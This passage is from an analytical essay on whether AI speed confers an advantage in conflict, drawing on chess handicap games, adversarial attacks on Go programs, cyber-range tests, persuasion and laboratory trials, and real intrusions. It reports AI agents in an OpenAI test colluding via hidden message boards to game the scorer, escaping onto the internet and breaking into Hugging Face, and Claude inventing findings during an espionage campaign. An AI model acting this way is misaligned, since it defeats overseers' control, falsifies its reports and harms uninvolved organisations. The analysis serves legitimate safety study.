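| Leela | Queen for a knight | Xiong, blitz | 14–20 |
| Stockfish | Queen | titotal | 1–9 |

The last row does not show that an extra queen makes every amateur safe. Stockfish chooses its moves as if its opponent will reply well, which is a poor assumption when it can win only if the opponent blunders. Leela's odds versions train for handicap games, and a commenter under the LessWrong post says they practise against programs that imitate human play. In Kaufman's tests against such programs, the odds versions did far better than ordinary engines. He thinks a human needs to be close to International Master strength to break even with Leela at queen odds in blitz. Knowing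 how people make mistakes therefore seems to make up for a great deal of missing material.

The player with more material also has to know how to use it. In a passage that titotal quotes, Kaufman estimates that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to a player near International Master level, 600 to a player rated 1800, and perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old. As a child, titotal often lost to a father who had given up his queen as a handicap.

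The LessWrong post covers still larger handicaps, up to a queen and two rooks, using thousands of online games. One commenter, who had played perhaps 15 normal games, beat Leela after about nine attempts when it was missing its bishops and knights. He could exchange pieces until Leela had few enough possible moves for him to check each one for danger. In the extreme case, a player with only a king can't checkmate anyone, no matter how fast that player thinks.

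The data probably make Leela look stronger than it is. People who start winning tend to stop or choose a smaller advantage, and people who keep losing may keep playing. Players copy Leela's quick pace and make mistakes they would normally avoid. The games are unrated, so people resign easily. The post's author guesses that these effects inflate Leela's estimated ratings by a couple of hundred points. One user had played more than a thousand of the games in one group.

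titotal was replying to Robert Miles, who had compared a war against a superhuman AI to an amateur's game against a grandmaster, in which the amateur simply can't expect to win. The experiment shows that the comparison depends on the material each side has. titotal adds that it is hard to outthink a missile on its way to your server farm. A commenter answers that a hostile AI would not reveal itself while it was still that weak. Both points are reasonable, and which matters more depends on whether people detect the AI while they still have their advantage.

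### Real-time games with slower reactions

In chess, each side gets one move per turn however fast it thinks. Players in real-time computer games don't take turns, so a faster player can act more often. DeepMind's AlphaStar played one such game, the war game StarCraft II. OpenAI Five, a team of five programs, played another, Dota 2, in which two teams fight over a map. *AI's Inhuman Advantage* (Scharre, 2023) reviews how such programs fought.

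Scharre writes that the programs were effectively invincible in small fights when their speed wasn't limited, because they could dodge enemy fire. Developers therefore often slowed them down. OpenAI delayed its programs' reactions by 200 milliseconds, which was meant to match human reaction times. The programs still answered attacks faster than human players could, and they timed joint attacks precisely enough to do only the damage needed to destroy a target. The final version won 99.4% of more than 7,000 online games.

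The delay slowed the programs' reactions but didn't limit how much they could watch at once. A person concentrates on the part of the map where the fighting is, while a program can take in all of the map it is allowed to see. Programs also make fewer careless mistakes. After playing AlphaStar, the professional Grzegorz Komincz realised how much his own play relied on forcing errors from human opponents. Without superhuman reactions, the programs still had advantages in attention, precision and coordination. Scharre gives no matched results with and without the delay, so we can't tell how much each advantage mattered.

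The programs reacted quickly but were not adaptable. In one match OpenAI let the audience choose the programs' characters, and the audience picked a bad team. The programs kept using familiar tactics that didn't suit the team, and played poorly. Whenever Dota 2's developer changed the game, OpenAI's researchers had to alter the model by hand in what they called "surgery".

The poker program Libratus had similar gaps, but its developers closed them quickly. Professionals occasionally found situations that it had not worked out in advance and did better there. The developers had Libratus calculate those situations overnight, so its opponents could exploit a gap only until the next morning.

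### Blind spots in superhuman Go programs

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for weaknesses in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an attacking program by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo and letting it query KataGo's neural network about any position. The attacker first won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. When the researchers changed KataGo to prevent this, the attacker lost all 1,000 games. They then trained a new attacker against the repaired version, which exposed a much deeper weakness.

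In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The new attacker got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99%, and it often detected the danger only one move before the capture. The attacker beat KataGo in over 97% of games but lost to human amateurs, who don't fall for the trick.

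KataGo improved slowly as it examined more positions per move. At about 4,000 positions, enough to make it far stronger than any human, the attacker won 97% of the games. At ten million, which takes over an hour per move on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. That is a gain of roughly 460 Elo points from about 11 doublings, or 40 points per doubling. The comparison with 130 points for human chess players is loose because the games are different, but most of KataGo's extra search clearly went to positions it evaluated wrongly.

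One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick by studying the attacker's games. Without a computer's help, he beat a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server more than 90% of the time. He also won after giving it a head start of nine stones, with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. KataGo lost to someone who knew its weakness, even though it calculated faster, was more skilled overall and, with the head start, had more stones on the board.

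KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of the program's training games from positions with these rings. The updated program learned to beat the original attacker. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of games against a version that examined 4,096 positions per move.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The first was the extra training on ring positions that later versions of KataGo had received. The second was nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns to train against each other. The third was a new program built with a vision transformer, a different design of neural network, in case KataGo's design was to blame. Each defence failed against a newly trained attacker, even when the defending program examined 65,536 positions per move.

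| Defence | Games won by a new attacker |
|---|---|
| More training on ring positions | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Different neural network | 78% |

The defences did increase the computing needed for an attack. After the nine rounds, one newly trained attacker won 81% of games when the defender examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it examined 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against a known attack takes less computing than finding a new attack. In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defenders. But each defender stopped learning before its new attacker started, so it could not adapt to that attacker.

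In December 2025, *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* still listed the attacks among the imperfections of superhuman Go programs. It also noted that ELF OpenGo, another such program, often misplayed ladders, a pattern people teach to beginners.

These results give people some hope against a hostile AI, because a superhuman opponent can have a weakness that an ordinary person can exploit. But KataGo's users had not found this weakness in about three years of public use. Finding it took a fixed copy of the program and about 14% as much computing as KataGo's training. A hostile AI is unlikely to allow its opponents that much practice. If defenders rely on a widely available AI system, however, a hostile actor can practise on its own copy, as it can with the hospital's software.

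### What board games leave out

Games may exaggerate the advantage of superhuman skill because their rules never change and the program has them from the start, so it can practise without running experiments. Leela can also lose thousands of games and start again, while an AI that fails in a real attack may not get another chance.

The human players also had no computer help. With Stockfish's advice and an extra rook, an ordinary club player would almost certainly beat Leela, because the advice would prevent the errors Leela needs to win. A real defender could use such help, but it would be much less useful if the defender trusted a program with a blind spot like KataGo's.

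But games also rule out several ways a hostile AI could win. A chess program can't invent a new piece, persuade enemy knights to switch sides, hide its pieces or run copies of itself to put more on the board. titotal expects secrecy, new technology and betrayal to favour the more intelligent side in a real conflict, and thinks an AI might therefore overcome a much larger disadvantage than a missing queen.

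Turn-taking also protects slow players, whereas someone attacking a hospital might make hundreds of moves before its defenders make their first.

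## Controlled trials in hacking, persuasion and laboratory work

Breaking into a computer network is mostly thinking, because the attacker rarely waits for anything except another machine. Persuading someone also takes thinking, but the attacker has to wait for the other person to read and reply. Making a virus in a laboratory takes manual work, equipment and days of waiting for cells to grow. If slow steps limit a fast attacker, as Amdahl's formula suggests, AI should have its largest advantage in hacking and its smallest in the laboratory.

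### A simulated company network

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, which has about 20 computers. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was the first to take over the whole network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10.

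None of these numbers gives a speed factor. AISI plotted the models' progress against the tokens they used, up to 100 million per attempt, not hours. The 20 hours is an estimate of how long people would take, so it indicates difficulty, as METR's time horizon does.

The models started with access to the network. It had no active defenders, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so a slow attacker would have done just as well as a fast one. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against good defences.

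Without defenders, an attacker can also make up for failures by trying again. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the cost of a 100-million-token attempt with Claude Opus 4.6 at about $85. A model that succeeds 30% of the time would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. In a real network, each failed attempt might warn the defenders.

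The same AISI report compared closed models with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards. The open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. People who want to do harm may therefore get abilities like these soon after the leading companies do.

### A harder network, timed in hours

In December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, a network with stronger protections and no planted route for an attacker. GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 attempts that ran to the end, as Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt.

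This time AISI reported how long the runs took. The median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, or about 1,300 a second. A model typically writes only about 100 a second, so most of those tokens were probably text that the model read. This is why we can't work out from the token counts for The Last Ones how many hours those attacks took. To calculate k for Zero Energy, we would also need a human time for the same network, which the press reports don't give.

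The 2.8-fold difference in speed between the two Astra models could still matter a great deal. If defenders needed 30 hours to stop an attack, as in the earlier hospital example, they would stop GPT-6 Astra's median run in time, but GPT-6.2 Astra's would finish before they could stop it.

Zero Energy's computers ran automatic protection software, but Help Net Security notes that no people or AI systems responded to the intrusion, so the models were not racing against defenders. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error let them start deeper inside the network than intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the results gave no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But larger budgets or human help could improve the results,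 which is why AISI called them "a floor, not a ceiling", a phrase quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez et al., 2026) tested an AI attacker on several simulated networks, with and without AI defenders. On two of them, with 6 and 30 computers, the best defence cut the attacker's success from 100% to zero. On a more realistic company network, the attacker advanced a third as fast as it did without AI defenders and gained control of 45% fewer computers.

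A smaller defending model detected the attacker on that company network ten times sooner than the larger model did. It then failed to replace stolen passwords and locked itself out. The attacker took over 11 of 13 computers, the same number as with no defender, so the faster detection didn't reduce the losses because the response was so poor.

These results come from researchers with commercial interests. Most work for Alias Robotics, a Spanish company that develops AI security tools, and the others include staff of a company that sells simulated networks.

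### How the 3,600-fold claim arose

Alias Robotics also made a much larger claim about the speed of CAI, its software that lets language models carry out security tests. Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025) reported in *CAI* that the software was "up to 3,600× faster than humans in specific tasks" and 11 times faster overall. The abstract of a later paper, *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (Mayoral-Vilches, Rass and colleagues, 2026), says that CAI operates 3,600 times faster than humans, without limiting this to specific tasks, though the body of the paper mentions the 11-fold average.

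Many of the human times come from Hack The Box, a website where people practise security skills, and are the times of the first person to solve each task. The ratios nearest to 3,600 are for two puzzles rated "very easy", which CAI solved in about a minute each. The first human times for both were 55 hours, differing by only one minute. Probably nobody seriously tried the puzzles until someone sat down and solved both, since skilled people are unlikely to need two days for very easy puzzles.

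The same method gives a ratio of 21,975 for another very easy puzzle, which CAI solved in 19 seconds and the first human solved in nearly five days. In another case, CAI took 94 seconds and the first human took ten. These ratios depend heavily on when people started.

Hack The Box's complete machines are simulated computers that take many steps to break into. People compete harder to be first on these than on the puzzles, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues themselves call them a more realistic test. Across eleven machines, CAI took 27 hours and the fastest humans took 16. CAI was faster on only one, and it had human help on some tasks. But it was compared with the fastest of many competitors, so it may still have been faster than a typical skilled person.

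The 11-fold average is the total human time on 54 challenges divided by CAI's total time. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also break it down by difficulty.

| Difficulty | CAI's total time | Human total time | Human time divided by CAI's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy | 18 minutes | 9 days 21 hours | 799 |
| Easy | 7.4 hours | 7.2 hours | 0.98 |
| Medium | 8.3 hours | 4 days 2 hours | 11 |
| Hard | 10.5 hours | 9.6 hours | 0.91 |
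| Insane | 4.8 hours | 3.1 hours | 0.65 |

The three very easy puzzles with the longest human times account for 64% of all human time. Leaving them out reduces the average from 11 to about 4. The lower figure isn't a fair estimate either, because it excludes the cases that favour CAI most, but it shows how much the average depends on three doubtful times.

When researchers time many tasks and put the largest speed ratio in the abstract, one unusually slow human time can determine that figure. Someone later leaves out the words "up to" and presents a result from one puzzle as a general fact about AI. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues use the 3,600-fold figure to argue that human processes for responding to attacks are becoming bottlenecks. That may be true, but very easy puzzles that nobody was racing to solve are poor evidence for it.

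Alias Robotics has a commercial reason to prefer large numbers. Its sales page, *Benchmarking*, advertises AI that is "11× faster than the best human hackers". The page also lists cryptography as "0.47× faster", meaning CAI took about twice as long as people. But the researchers published their unfavourable results too, so anyone can check the claim.

Journalists can exaggerate in the same way even when they have nothing to sell. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* takes its headline from the fastest of 12 runs. The article also gives the median time, which was nearly three times as long.

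Other contests suggest a smaller advantage. Anthropic reports that Claude kept pace with the fastest human team for about 17 minutes in a Hack The Box competition, partly because several copies worked on different challenges at once. According to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*, teams using AI in another competition were slightly slower on average than human-only teams, but the best of them were several times faster than the best human-only teams. The best human-only team still solved more challenges than the best team using AI.

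### Slowing a persuasive AI down

The persuasion trials are better evidence about speed, because the researchers slowed the AI down. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with either a human or an AI, assigned at random. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

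The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the policies, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted opinions 8.3 points more than the control conversation did, and the AI beat them by 4.6 points.

In the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned after eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The researchers also added a slowed AI, which had to write replies about as long as a debater's and wait about as long before sending them.

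| Persuader | Words per reply | Delay before reply | Shift in opinion, compared with control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | About 10 points |
| Slowed AI | 55 | 92 seconds | About 10 points |
| AI at full speed | 294 | Under 1 second | About 14 points |

When limited to human speed and reply length, the AI tied with the coached debaters, who were some of the best human debaters. Its advantage over them therefore came from writing more and faster. The design doesn't separate the effects of length and speed, because no AI wrote long replies slowly or short replies instantly.

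Hackenburg and colleagues think the amount of information matters most for persuasion. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and 12 when slowed. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims. People mostly couldn't tell which claims were false. The researchers didn't assign the number of claims at random, so something else that varied with it could explain part of the effect. But if they are right about the amount of information, a dishonest persuader would lose little persuasive power by not checking its facts.

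At full speed the AI produced at least 490 times as many words per second as it did when slowed, but shifted opinions only about 1.4 times as far. The reader still had to read and answer each reply. Holding many conversations at once could multiply the harm, but only if enough people agreed to talk.

The third experiment compared the AI with 19 professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm, who had typically had around 10,000 such conversations. The AI beat them by 5.9 points. In the fourth, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, while the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

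That is why the AI is said to have been more than three times as effective as the canvassers, but the ratio is uncertain. The canvassers' true effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, which gives ratios from about 2 to 14 if the AI's effect is held at 21.3 pence. The researchers didn't test a slowed AI in this experiment, so nobody knows how much of the difference came from speed.

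Most of the effect on opinions faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the humans' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on new donations. Fading matters less to a thief, who may need a nurse's cooperation for only a minute, than to someone who wants lasting political support.

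A nurse might also be harder to persuade than the people in these trials, who were paid volunteers with little to lose and had agreed to talk to a stranger, typically for 10 to 14 minutes. Outside a trial, most people could stop replying. The human persuaders were also at a disadvantage because they couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply.

### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial run in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. The researchers gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the best language models of the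 time, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

The main test was a sequence of three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed it (5.2%), and 5 of the 76 without AI did (6.6%). A difference of one person doesn't suggest that AI made people worse at the tasks.

With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Before it began, Hong and colleagues assumed success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculate that, at the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

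After seeing the results, the researchers pooled the evidence from all five tasks to get a more sensitive estimate. It suggests that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could be a reduction of about a quarter, no effect, or more than a doubling. For the whole core sequence, the same method gives 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Given the 6.6% success rate without AI, that interval implies a success rate with AI of about 4.6% to 15.5%. If thousands of people were trying to make a virus, an increase from 6.6% to 15.5% would be serious.

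The interval covers only the kind of help that Hong and colleagues tested. Their participants had to know what to ask, recognise wrong answers and carry out the advice despite their lack of practice. An AI that far surpassed human experts might find an easier method, direct skilled staff, control laboratory robots, or watch a novice through a camera and correct every movement. The models in the trial were more than a year behind the ones that broke into Zero Energy. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that the most advanced AI could do.

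The work in these trials was also easier than a real project would be, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials or link the tasks into one continuous process. Those steps are slow, and a person acting in secret would have to complete them with or without AI.

### Whether physical steps explain the difference

The results fit the idea that physical steps limit what AI can do. AI systems took over whole networks without help, were moderately more persuasive than champions, and made no clear difference to novices who had to handle cells. But other differences between the studies could also explain this pattern. The hacking tests used the newest models and the laboratory trial used the oldest. The AI acted alone in hacking and persuasion, but advised beginners in the laboratory. The hacking tests had no human control group, while the persuasion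 trials used experts and the laboratory trial used novices.

The age of the models alone could account for much of the difference. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, while GPT-6 Astra completed every uninterrupted attempt on the same network, with the same physical demands. A trial with only the older model would have suggested that AI couldn't do the task.

Some details of the laboratory trial also don't fit the simple explanation. AI helped most with growing cells, which takes careful handling. Of the participants with AI, 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of those without it, and those with AI succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. AI was less useful for assembling DNA, where much of the difficulty was choosing the right pieces. Participants with AI ordered materials sooner but were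 no more likely to order the right ones, because the models often gave wrong answers. The models seem to have failed at the thinking this task required, and running them faster would only have produced the wrong answers sooner.

To tell these causes apart, researchers would have to give the same model to novices and experts, with and without laboratory robots, and measure thinking time and waiting time separately.

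## What attacks on real systems show

The networks that AI models took over in AISI's tests had no people defending them. Real organisations have staff who can notice an intruder, change passwords and disconnect machines, so a real attacker also has to succeed before they respond. In most of the real attacks involving AI known so far, people were using it to do harm, but in one, AI agents broke into a company that nobody had told them to attack.

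### A spying campaign that used Claude

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that someone was using its Claude models to break into other organisations' computers. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group had broken into "a handful" of them.

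The operators chose the targets and told Claude that they worked for security firms testing a client's defences. Claude then did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, at times carrying out several operations a second, while the operators approved the main steps. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and breaking in, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its work. In another, Claude spent two to six hours copying and sorting a database, and the operator's review took five to twenty minutes.

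At this pace, human approval hardly slows an attack. If Claude works for four hours and the operator for ten minutes, removing the operator would shorten the job by only about 4%. With a model ten times as fast, Claude's work would take 24 minutes, and the operator's ten minutes would be nearly 30% of the total. Both figures hold only if the operator is at the desk when Claude finishes.

Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check everything.

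The sustained activity eventually exposed the campaign. Anthropic then spent ten days tracing it, banning accounts as it found them and warning the targets. Ten days is enough time for 40 consecutive six-hour jobs, so the group didn't need Claude's speed to finish any single break-in. Speed mainly let a few people work on many targets at once.

A security blogger, mbgsec (2025), calls the attackers capable but not sophisticated, and very noisy. The blogger also complains that Anthropic published no technical evidence that would let others investigate, so outsiders can't check the figure of 80 to 90%. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, since it sells AI and its report recommends using AI for defence.

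### Six hundred firewalls with weak passwords

A less skilled attacker reached far more targets. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), a report from Amazon Web Services, describes a Russian-speaking criminal or small group that took over more than 600 firewalls in more than 55 countries. A firewall controls the traffic into and out of a network. The attacks lasted from 11 January to 18 February 2026, so the attacker took over about 15 a day.

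The attacker got in through firewall login pages that the owners had left open to the internet, with weak passwords and no second check such as a code sent to a phone, so it didn't need to find a flaw in the firewalls themselves. It then got deep into several organisations' internal networks and copied complete databases of scrambled passwords. It also targeted backup servers, as criminals often do before they lock up a victim's files and demand a ransom.

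The attacker mostly failed when it tried anything beyond the easiest routes. Targets had installed patches or closed the connections it needed, and its notes describe one victim's most important systems as "well-protected". The attacker got accurate commands from AI but couldn't work out what to do when they failed, so it moved on to easier victims.

Criminals used ordinary programs to guess passwords long before language models existed. AI mainly helped here by writing the tools and plans for someone who couldn't have written them alone. AWS says so many custom tools would normally suggest a well-resourced team of developers. More speed would have let the attacker try more firewalls, but it wouldn't have helped against the ones with strong passwords.

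### Fifteen hundred commands an hour

Better evidence on raw speed comes from CrowdStrike, an American security company. According to the Russian technology site iXBT, CrowdStrike found four previously unknown groups that had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in attacks between May and August 2026. In one campaign, against medical organisations in Argentina, one agent chose the tasks and another carried them out. When a target blocked the first attempt to break in, the agents changed tactics after 29 seconds. Seventeen minutes after that, they had five scrambled passwords from the server that manages the network's accounts.

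The attackers got into at least 15 medical organisations and stole medical records from at least one. Speed probably did make a difference here. If blocking an attack delays a human attacker for an hour, the defenders can use it to look for other weak points, but a delay of half a minute is too short for them to do anything by hand.

CrowdStrike estimates that an AI agent can run about 1,500 commands an hour, compared with a few dozen for a person. Meyers, a CrowdStrike executive, told SiliconANGLE about an agent that ran 1,100 commands in 58 minutes. If a person runs 40 commands an hour, an agent running 1,500 is about 38 times as fast. This ratio isn't the agent's speed factor, k, because a person who stops to think may avoid many commands that an agent tries and abandons.

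Attacks in general have also become faster. CrowdStrike (2026) reported that criminals in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first computer they entered to another, and the fastest took 27 seconds. The average in 2018 was 1 hour 58 minutes, according to iXBT. AI agents can't account for all of this, because the average covers criminals of every kind. The median time for one criminal group to pass stolen access to another also fell, from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Automating the handover probably explains that drop better than faster thinking does.

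CrowdStrike sells defences against fast attacks, so it has a commercial incentive to publicise the fastest ones. Earlier editions of its annual threat hunting report covered only intrusions with a person at the keyboard, as SiliconANGLE points out, while the 2026 edition includes automated attacks. A rise between editions may therefore come partly from the change in method.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

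The Hugging Face attack started in July 2026, during an OpenAI test of its models' hacking ability. The test used ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises that included 198 no model had ever solved. Some of those were impossible. Agents that got stuck on these exercises began looking for ways to cheat.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents OpenAI had meant to keep apart discovered a way to leave each other messages. Around 700 went on to take part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to look for clues about how OpenAI's automatic scorer worked.

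Within hours of the first message, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers without doing the exercises. They didn't submit those answers, because they assumed, according to their recorded reasoning, that the scorer would check how they had got each one. They spent days attacking another company to get around this check, which OpenAI had never switched on, as far as METR could tell.

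| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A security alert leads OpenAI staff to an earlier ExploitGym run, and they let it continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal server, and shuts it down |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts the tests |
| 8 July | Agents get onto the internet and set up a new message board |
| 10 July | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed online |
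| 11 July | Agents run their first commands on a Hugging Face machine |
| 12 July | Agents gain administrator access to Hugging Face systems, and many agents' runs end |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack and stops the tests |

According to OpenAI, the agents went from running commands on one machine to having high-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. They ran commands on 41 machines, read some private data and copied four private collections of code. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that the agents tampered with the public models or software that its users download.

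Hugging Face shut the agents out about two days after they ran their first command there. At a quarter of the speed, the progress they made in 13 hours would have taken 52, and they would probably have run out of time, so speed seems to have mattered in this case. But nobody has measured how long a skilled human team would have needed, so we can't calculate k or say that people would have failed.

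### Persistence and numbers

The hundreds of agents that attacked Hugging Face together left records of far fewer actions per hour than the 1,500 CrowdStrike attributes to a single agent. Hugging Face says it recovered about 17,600 of their actions from four and a half days, or roughly 160 an hour (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*). noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* puts the busiest day, 11 July, at 7,677 actions, or 320 an hour.

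If a person can run 40 commands an hour, eight people working around the clock could have matched even the busiest day. The comparison is rough because an action isn't always one command and Hugging Face couldn't recover everything. The count also leaves out the agents' reasoning and the more than 70,000 messages and files they exchanged.

Fortune (2026) reports that most of the recovered actions failed. That mattered less with hundreds of agents, because only one had to find a way in. One agent found the exposed credentials and posted them, and later found a way to make Hugging Face's server reveal data. After another agent repeated the method and shared it, hundreds joined in. A single agent working 700 times faster could have made as many attempts, but the group succeeded without any agent being that fast.

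METR thinks the group reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing the test, to get information for the others. But agents also got in each other's way, and a number seem to have crashed their own machines. METR couldn't tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

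Persistence also played a large part. OpenAI had trained the main model involved to keep working on hard problems, and found that agents given longer to reason were more likely to join the message board. The 198 unsolved exercises made up 22% of the test but 93% of the exercises the agents discussed on the board. A human tester would probably have reported the exercise as broken and stopped working on it.

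SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* concludes that the agents' speed and autonomy were new, but their techniques were familiar. It recommends familiar defenses, such as giving each account as little access as possible. That conclusion may understate the agents' skill, because they also found several previously unknown flaws in the software OpenAI was using.

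The limited damage is weak evidence of what a hostile AI would do. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but they were trying to pass a test, not to harm Hugging Face. An AI that wanted to destroy data could have used the same access to try. OpenAI had also switched off safeguards it uses in its products, and it says that in early experiments one of these would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

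### How the defenders used AI

Hugging Face detected the attack when its software, which uses a language model to sort through security alerts, linked several of them. The company then had AI agents go through more than 17,000 recorded events to establish what the attackers had done, which took hours instead of the usual days.

Those hours cover only the reconstruction. The attackers were inside Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half days, according to a passage from the company's timeline that skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. Much of that time fell on a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day, which suggests somebody could have responded sooner.

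The investigators also faced an obstacle that the attackers didn't. Hugging Face's staff first sent the attack records to commercial AI models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that they could run on their own computers. A hospital without computers able to run such a model might have lost more time.

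OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents sooner. An internal team had seen agents using an earlier message board in late May, and the alert of 27 June came 11 days before the agents set up the new one. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. The software detected the activity on 27 June, but people decided to let the test continue, and detecting it a hundred times faster wouldn't have changed that decision.

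OpenAI found out almost by accident that it was responsible for the attack. It asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials that OpenAI's investigators had found, but Hugging Face had already cancelled them because of the attack (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against Hugging Face*).

### Where the response time goes

In a smaller case, detecting the attack took far less time than responding to it. In September 2026, attackers used two previously unknown flaws to get into the ticketing system of DIVD, a Dutch institute that finds and reports security flaws. AI agents carried out the rest of the attack. iXBT reports that DIVD's team noticed the break-in after 19 minutes, needed 19 hours to prepare a first response, and took another 9 hours to contain the attack.

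Amdahl's formula applies to defenders too. Detection took about 1% of those 28 hours, so instant detection would have saved almost no time. Preparing the first response in one hour instead of 19 would have made the whole defence 2.7 times as fast.

The long delay also means that the attackers may have been faster than they needed to be. In the fastest cases that Palo Alto Networks, another security company, investigated, attackers went from first access to stealing data in 72 minutes. That was four times as fast as a year earlier, which implies nearly five hours then. Both attackers would succeed against a team that needs 28 hours, but only the faster one would succeed against a team that contains every attack within two hours. Defenders who get quicker can therefore make an attacker's speed matter more, until they are quick enough to stop both.

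Even two hours may be too long. Amazon reports that an AI agent completed an attack on one of its decoy systems in 12 minutes 42 seconds. Decoys are built to attract attackers, so this time is closer to the agent's best case than to how long an attack on a well-run company would take.

The cases suggest a rough division between work that defenders can automate and decisions that people will probably want to keep.

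| Stage | Defenders can automate | People usually decide |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting | Sorting alerts and linking related ones | Which alerts justify waking someone |
| Understanding | Reconstructing what the attacker did | Whether the activity is an attack or a harmless test |
| Containing | Cancelling passwords, disconnecting machines | Whether to shut down a service that others need |
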